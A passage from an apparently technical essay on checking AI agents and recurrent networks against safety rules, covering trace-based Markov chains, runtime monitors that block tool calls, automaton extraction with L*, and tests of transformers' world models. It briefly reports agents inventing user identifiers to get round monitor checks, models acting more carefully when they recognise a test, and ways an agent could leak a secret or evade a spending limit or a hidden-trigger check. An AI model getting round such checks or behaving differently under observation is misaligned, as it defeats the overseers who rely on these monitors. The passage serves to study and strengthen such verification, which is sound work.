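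A chain also describes the agent and its surroundings together. Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the customer-service runs of four language models, and it had a transition for every step that any of the four took. They conclude that the tools and tasks shape the automaton more than the model does. A new model could therefore fit an old automaton perfectly and still delete without confirmation more often than the old model did. A redesigned confirmation dialog may also change the chain even if the model stays the same.

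The next step may depend on history that the state doesn't contain. Cho and colleagues use the last action as the state, so their automata have one state per symbol plus an initial one. If an obedient agent produces "cod" and "ocd" at least twice each, the resulting automaton allows a run to start with o and allows d to follow o, so it also accepts "od", which breaks the deletion rule. The method also drops most transitions that occur only once in the recordings, so it could remove a single real violation.

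Knowing the last action removes much of the uncertainty about the next one. For one coding agent, the uncertainty fell from 2.16 bits to 1.06, and also knowing the action before that reduced it to 0.80. Adding "confirmation pending" to the state would let the chain track the deletion rule exactly, but its probabilities would still be averages. An agent might delete without asking 1% of the time overall but 20% of the time after five confirmations in a row.

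Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, test for such dependence before they trust a chain. They fit one model that uses the last state and another that uses the last two, and keep the simpler one only if

−2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁) > 0,

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ measure how well the two models fit and k₁ and k₂ count their parameters. A second test can reveal whether the chance of finishing changes during a run. So far they have validated the method only on controlled traces, and a dependence on something 20 steps back could pass both tests.

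An agent may behave differently in use than in recorded tests. Real users make requests that the test tasks don't include, and a model that recognises a test may act more carefully in it. The monitor's warnings also change what happens next. Wang and colleagues learn their chains before deployment and do not update them, so after a warning the agent is in a situation that the recordings don't cover.

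### Checking each action directly

A developer can avoid most of these problems by enforcing the rule instead of predicting whether the agent will follow it. A program sits between the agent and its tools, runs the specification automaton on the actual events, and blocks any call that would lead to a violation. It needs no traces or assumptions about history, and it works the same way when the model changes.

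*VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind, which turns each pending tool call into a typed event and tracks which file or result it concerns. This lets it enforce a rule such as "validate a result before using it" for that particular result. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) does the same for parts of European data protection law, including consent and the right to erasure, with a monitor that intercepts every tool call and model output. Both systems still need an abstraction function, but an extracted model would need one too.

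Some agents follow a workflow that their developers have already defined as a graph, so no automaton needs to be extracted. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes against rules in under a second. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed a rule that required human approval. The method doesn't cover agents that plan as they go.

An agent can still fail at its tasks when a monitor blocks its forbidden actions. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions by customer-service agents, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. The agents invented user identifiers to get around the checks, and many got stuck. The study used two fairly small open models, so stronger models may do better. Another system, Agent-C, makes the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one.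 It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%, and GPT-5 also completed a larger share of tasks.

### Four candidate rules

| Rule | Alphabet | Can software detect the symbols exactly? | Is the rule regular? | Is direct enforcement simpler? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm before each deletion | Confirm, delete, other | Yes, with a confirmation button and a single delete tool | Yes, three states | Yes |
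| Send nothing after reading a secret | Read secret, send, other | Yes, if secrets carry labels and all traffic uses one gateway | Yes, three states | Yes |
| Keep total spending within a limit | Payment amounts, other | Yes, if all payments go through one service | Only for a fixed limit and a smallest unit of money | Yes, by far |
| Keep refusing a request after the first refusal | Forbidden request, refusal, compliance, other | No | Yes, once the symbols are known | Only approximately |

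**Confirmation before deletion.** If the agent can run arbitrary commands, the automaton's symbols no longer identify every deletion, because a script can also delete or overwrite a file. The developer then has to use the operating system's file permissions to prevent this. Each confirmation should also apply to a particular file, so the automaton needs a register to store the file's name. In practice, the confirmation button can issue a one-time code for that file, and the delete tool can refuse to run without it. A model of the agent could still show when it tries to delete files without permission, which is useful for improving the agent but isn't needed to block the deletion.

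An automaton can check the rule that an agent must not send anything after reading a secret. It starts in a clean state, moves to a second state when the agent reads a secret, and reports a violation if the agent then sends anything. A web search counts as sending, because the query can carry the secret. The automaton must stay in the second state across sessions, or the agent could save the secret in a file and send it the next day. This rule also blocks harmless messages. A more permissive rule, "never send the secret itself", would allow them, but checking it requires recognising the secret in a message, which software can't do reliably if the agent has paraphrased or encoded it.

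A DFA for a $100 spending limit, with amounts in whole cents, needs 10,002 states, one for each permitted total from 0 to 10,000 cents and one for a violation. By the earlier formula, L* would need about a trillion queries to learn it. If the user can choose any limit, no single DFA can express the rule, and neither can a register automaton that only compares numbers, because the rule requires addition. A payment service can enforce the rule with one stored total and one comparison. The agent can bypass this check if it also has a card number that it can type into a website.

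An agent that has refused a request should keep refusing it. The automaton for this rule is trivial, but labelling messages with its symbols is hard. Software would have to decide whether a new request repeats the old one in other words, and whether an answer gives partial help. A user can also split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, so that no single message deserves to be labelled forbidden. A classifier can block many bad answers, but it will make mistakes.

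Extraction is more useful for this rule than for the others because the tester controls the user's side of the conversation. The input letters could be four fixed messages: repeat the request, rephrase it, give a good reason for it, or change the subject. Only the model's answers would then need a classifier. If the model's settings make its answers repeatable, L* can learn a Moore machine with the outputs "refuse" and "comply". The machine might show, for example, that the model complies after the third repetition.

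There are only 5,460 conversations of one to six such messages, so a tester could try them all. At twelve messages there are nearly 17 million, and a learned automaton can help choose which ones to run. Any failure it points to is confirmed once the model gives the forbidden answer. If no failure is found, that result applies only to conversations made from those four messages, and real users can write anything.

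## What does a failed extraction show about the model?

An extraction has clearly failed when it runs out of time, when its automaton keeps growing, or when the finished automaton often disagrees with the network. It has also failed if it stops at a small automaton before finding words on which that automaton and the network disagree. A tester may never notice this second kind of failure, because the extraction appears to have succeeded.

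Suppose an extraction from the deletion guard has run for an hour, and its latest automaton has 400 states instead of three. The guard may have learned the wrong rule. It may have learned a rule that no DFA can express, such as one that lets users save up confirmations. Its hidden state may drift on long words, as in the guard whose record of the user's confirmation gradually faded. Or the guard may be correct, and the extraction method may be inadequate or its time limit too short.

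If the automaton came from L*, its size shows that the guard is incorrect, because each of the 400 states reflects a real difference in the guard's answers. The states of an automaton built from regions of hidden vectors may not reflect such differences, so its size alone doesn't show that the guard is incorrect.

### Errors behind perfect scores

The LSTM that accepted "25.net" as an email address had perfect training and test scores. Weiss and colleagues found seven words that the network and the current hypothesis classified differently. Random sampling found none of them in 400 seconds. The network was wrong on three of the seven ("25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net"), and the hypothesis was wrong on the other four, including "@@y.net". A counterexample from L* is therefore not always a fault in the network, so a tester also has to compare it with the intended rule.

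The three errors prove that the network learned the wrong rule, but the 134-state automaton was too inaccurate to show what rule the network learned instead.

An extraction that times out can also produce an accurate automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained another LSTM to accept words in which the digits 1 to 5 all appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It too had perfect training and test scores. L* proposed the correct automaton for this language after 9.5 seconds, and a shorter search would have returned it. But 85 seconds later, the search found that the network also accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. When time ran out, the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on every training word and more than 99.9% of random words. It was nearly as large as the email automaton but far more accurate, so we can't judge how well an automaton describes its network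 from its size or from a time-out.

The GRU trained on balanced parentheses made no errors on its roughly 44,700 training words, which were nested up to 11 deep. L* had learned nesting to depth 8 when the search found an unbalanced word that the network accepted. The next automaton only resembled one for balanced parentheses. Weiss and colleagues attribute the error to overfitting. Unfamiliar depth alone doesn't explain it, since the training data went deeper than 8.

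### When the extraction looks successful

In one of 54 runs, Weiss and colleagues' method wrongly accepted a two-state automaton. The network it was extracted from was one of a group of three, and Weiss and colleagues report only the group's average agreement between automaton and network on random words, about 93%. If the other two automata matched their networks perfectly, this one agreed with its network on only about 80% of the words.

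An extracted automaton can have the right number of states and still be inaccurate. In another group, the extracted automata had 9, 10 and 10 states for target languages that needed 10, yet their average agreement was only 92% to 94%. A fresh random sample would expose errors this common but might not expose rarer ones. People can also misread a faithful automaton, as with the Atari policies that turned out to ignore the screen.

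### Does the automaton come from the network or the observer?

Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that an automaton read off hidden vectors can reflect how the observer divided up the network's states.

Some systems magnify small differences. One such system doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and keeps only the fractional part. Two starting values that differ by 0.001 are about half the range apart after nine steps. If an observer puts both in one region, that region will eventually lead to two different places, and smaller regions only delay the split. Kolen built a three-unit network that behaves like this. A thousand hidden vectors, all within 0.01 of one point, began with the same output. By step 17 their outputs differed, though the network had received no input that could explain the difference, and by step 50 the vectors had spread across the full range of states that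 the network settles into.

Kolen also describes a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's of almost the same length. The runs from wheels of every speed together form a language that needs a pushdown automaton. If the observer divides the circle into three parts instead of two, even a pushdown automaton isn't enough. The kind of machine needed to describe the same wheels therefore depends on how the observer divides the circle.

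This example depends on the observer being free to choose what to record. The deletion guard's task fixes the inputs as c, d or o and the outputs as "allow" or "refuse", so whether two histories ever lead to different answers depends only on the guard. Kolen defines a state in the same way, by its outputs for all possible future inputs. L* uses this definition directly, so the objection is much weaker against query methods. The objection applies again when someone has to choose the symbols, as with an agent whose actions a language model has sorted into categories.

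Other replies rely on stable clusters. Das and Mozer designed a network that clusters its states during training, on the assumption that the task needs a finite set of states and that noise has blurred them. Kolen objected that such designs build in the finite states that the extraction then finds. That criticism is fair if the aim is to discover how ordinary networks work, but the built-in states are a good reason for a developer to use these designs when the aim is a network that is easy to check.

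*Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995, revised 1996) describes a 1996 theorem by Casey that if a network reliably imitates a finite automaton, a fine enough grid will recover the automaton. The small guard with a region proof is such a network. Its regions were 0.1 wide, and every letter shrank them to less than 0.001, so small differences disappeared instead of growing.

### Networks with no small automaton to find

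Blair and Pollack devised a test of Kolen's concern. They trained networks with two hidden units on Tomita's small sets of examples for the seven benchmark languages. They then extracted an automaton from each network with a 200 × 200 grid and again with a 500 × 500 grid. As the grid gets finer, the number of states should settle if the network behaves like a finite automaton and keep growing if it doesn't.

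| Tomita language | States, coarse grid | States, fine grid | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | Still growing with finer grids |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | Still growing with finer grids |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 on both grids |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | – |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 on both grids |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | Still growing with finer grids |

All seven networks classified their training examples correctly, but five had apparently learned non-regular languages. A finite set of examples fits infinitely many languages, and Blair and Pollack suggest that a non-regular one may be easier for a small network to learn. Wiles, Blair and Bodén likewise report in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can generalise in ways that no DFA can match.

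The fourth network's weights moved by a total distance of only 0.004 between one pass through the training data and the next, but the extracted automaton shrank from as many as 2,564 states to four. A failed extraction may therefore apply only to one saved version of a network.

The test provides evidence about whether a network is regular but can't prove it either way. For the fifth language, the coarse grid gave too many states, and only the finer grid suggested that the network was regular.

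### Good predictions without a consistent map

Another approach starts from the correct automaton and tests whether a model's outputs are consistent with its states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gives a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. A state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states, far too many for L* to learn.

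They argue that checking whether the next move is legal is a weak test. Take a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players simply fill the board. A model that picks columns at random knows nothing about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal. They therefore propose two measures based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem:

- **Compression** uses two routes that lead to the same state. The tester samples 30 continuations that the model generates after one route. The pair passes only if, after the other route, the model gives every move in them a probability above 1%.
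- **Distinction** uses two routes that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true differences between their allowed continuations that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

| Training routes | Most likely next move is legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes under heavy detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
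| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | almost 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 51% |

For the last column, each of the model's moves had a 75% chance of being replaced by the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Without these detours, at least 96% of each model's routes were valid.

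They also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was not just making occasional errors while using a correct map.

The training data made a large difference in the board game Othello too, where a model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, and the others scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These models are all old now, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

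Compression is a strict measure because one bad move fails a pair, and 30 continuations of 40 moves contain 1,200 moves. If a model independently went wrong on one move in 2,000, about 45% of pairs would fail. A score of 0.50 therefore does not mean that the model confuses half the states.

### A correct map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's hidden vectors and reached a different conclusion. They could read the current intersection from these vectors with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then changed the encoded position to see whether the model used it. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the right move for the new position in more than half of the trials.

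Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the model losing track of its position. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. When a route is long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can replace it. In each of 146 pairs from the compression test, including the 94 that failed, the model had the correct position at the end of both routes. The errors came later, in the continuations. Moving the destination further away while keeping the routes the same lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17.

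This could also explain why random errors produced a better map, since errors that cluster on difficult routes may distort a map differently. But the explanation may be incomplete, because compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69 when Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move. The two models trained on shortest paths also had much weaker maps, with only 13% and 17% of intersections readable at the same accuracy, so the original conclusion still looks right for those models.

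A state can sometimes be decoded from a model that does not use it. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and found that in most of them the board position decoded from the hidden vectors had no causal role in the next move. They also object that the measures of Vafa and colleagues depend on an arbitrary probability threshold. Their test looks for a sequence of legal moves after which the model chooses an illegal one. All 24 models sometimes played illegal moves. For one model trained on 10 million random games, an opponent that always picked the move most likely to cause an error caused an illegal move in 97% of games. The rate was 17% when the opponent played the model's own preferred legal moves.

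For a safety check, a confirmed illegal move matters more than the dispute about maps. A deletion agent that represents confirmations perfectly but loses track of them in long sessions still deletes files without permission. The cause matters when fixing the agent, because improving its tracking may need different training from improving its rule.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, identified another way a model's states can be wrong. They trained models further on small datasets that gave each state a random label, then tested whether the models gave the same label to other sequences that led to the same state. The models tended to group together states that allow the same next moves, even when the moves allowed later differ. Suppose a rule requires two confirmations before a deletion. The same next events are legal after zero confirmations as after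 one, so a model could merge these two states and still pass a test of single steps.

Different training can help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes transformers that also learn to predict their own next hidden vector. The street map drawn from such a model's routes was visibly more consistent, but Beckmann and colleagues measured only a small gain in compression over an ordinary model of the same size, from 0.52 to 0.56.

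### Finding the cause

A tester can narrow down the cause of a failed extraction in four steps:

1. **Replay the counterexamples.** Run each one on the network and compare the answer with the written rule, to separate the network's faults from the automaton's.
2. **Plot the number of states against word length.** For each length n, count how many groups of words up to that length the network treats differently, using long enough endings to separate them. The correct deletion guard has three groups from length 1 onwards. A guard that lets users save up confirmations has n + 2, so the count never levels off. Plot agreement with the automaton in the same way, because a network may follow the rule only up to a certain length, as the parity transformers did.
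3. **Vary the seeds and the budget.** Repeat the extraction with different random test words and ten times the time limit. Then repeat it on other saved versions of the network and on networks trained from different starting weights.
4. **Run a control.** Build a network that implements a known automaton, with the same alphabet and a similar number of states, and use the same extractor and time limit. Then add a known fault, such as allowing everything after "ccc", and see whether the extractor finds it.

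The control with a fault is especially useful because it can reveal that an extractor accepts small automata too early. Because a hand-built network may have unusually tidy states, networks trained on known languages make a good second control. On such networks, Weiss and colleagues' extractor stopped with an automaton for exactly the target language in only two-thirds of runs, so a single failure on this control shows little.

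| Result | Explanation it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The network breaks the rule on short replayed words | It learned the wrong rule | A mistake in the written rule or the choice of symbols |
| The number of states rises steadily, and the counterexamples follow a pattern | It learned a non-regular rule | A regular rule with a very large automaton |
| States and agreement are stable up to some length, then change | Its state drifts, or it learned a shortcut | A rare trigger that needs a long word |
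| A larger budget gives a stable, faithful automaton | The first budget was too small | A fault that every search missed |
| Different random test words give different automata | The search for counterexamples is inadequate | A network with many irregular errors |
| The extractor also fails on the control | The method is inadequate | A control that is harder than the real network |

An extraction can fail for several reasons at once. A network may have learned a counting rule and also make scattered errors and drift on long words, so fixing one problem may only reveal the next.

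A failed extraction on its own is not evidence of deception. A network with a hidden trigger may need only a few more states than one without it, and a search that misses the trigger will return a small automaton. Extraction could therefore appear to succeed easily on a network with deliberately hidden behaviour. But it would almost certainly time out on a guard that has no hidden behaviour and tracks separate confirmations for 20 files.

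A failed extraction also doesn't show that the network's behaviour is incoherent. A guard that lets users save up confirmations can be consistent, yet no extracted DFA will match it.
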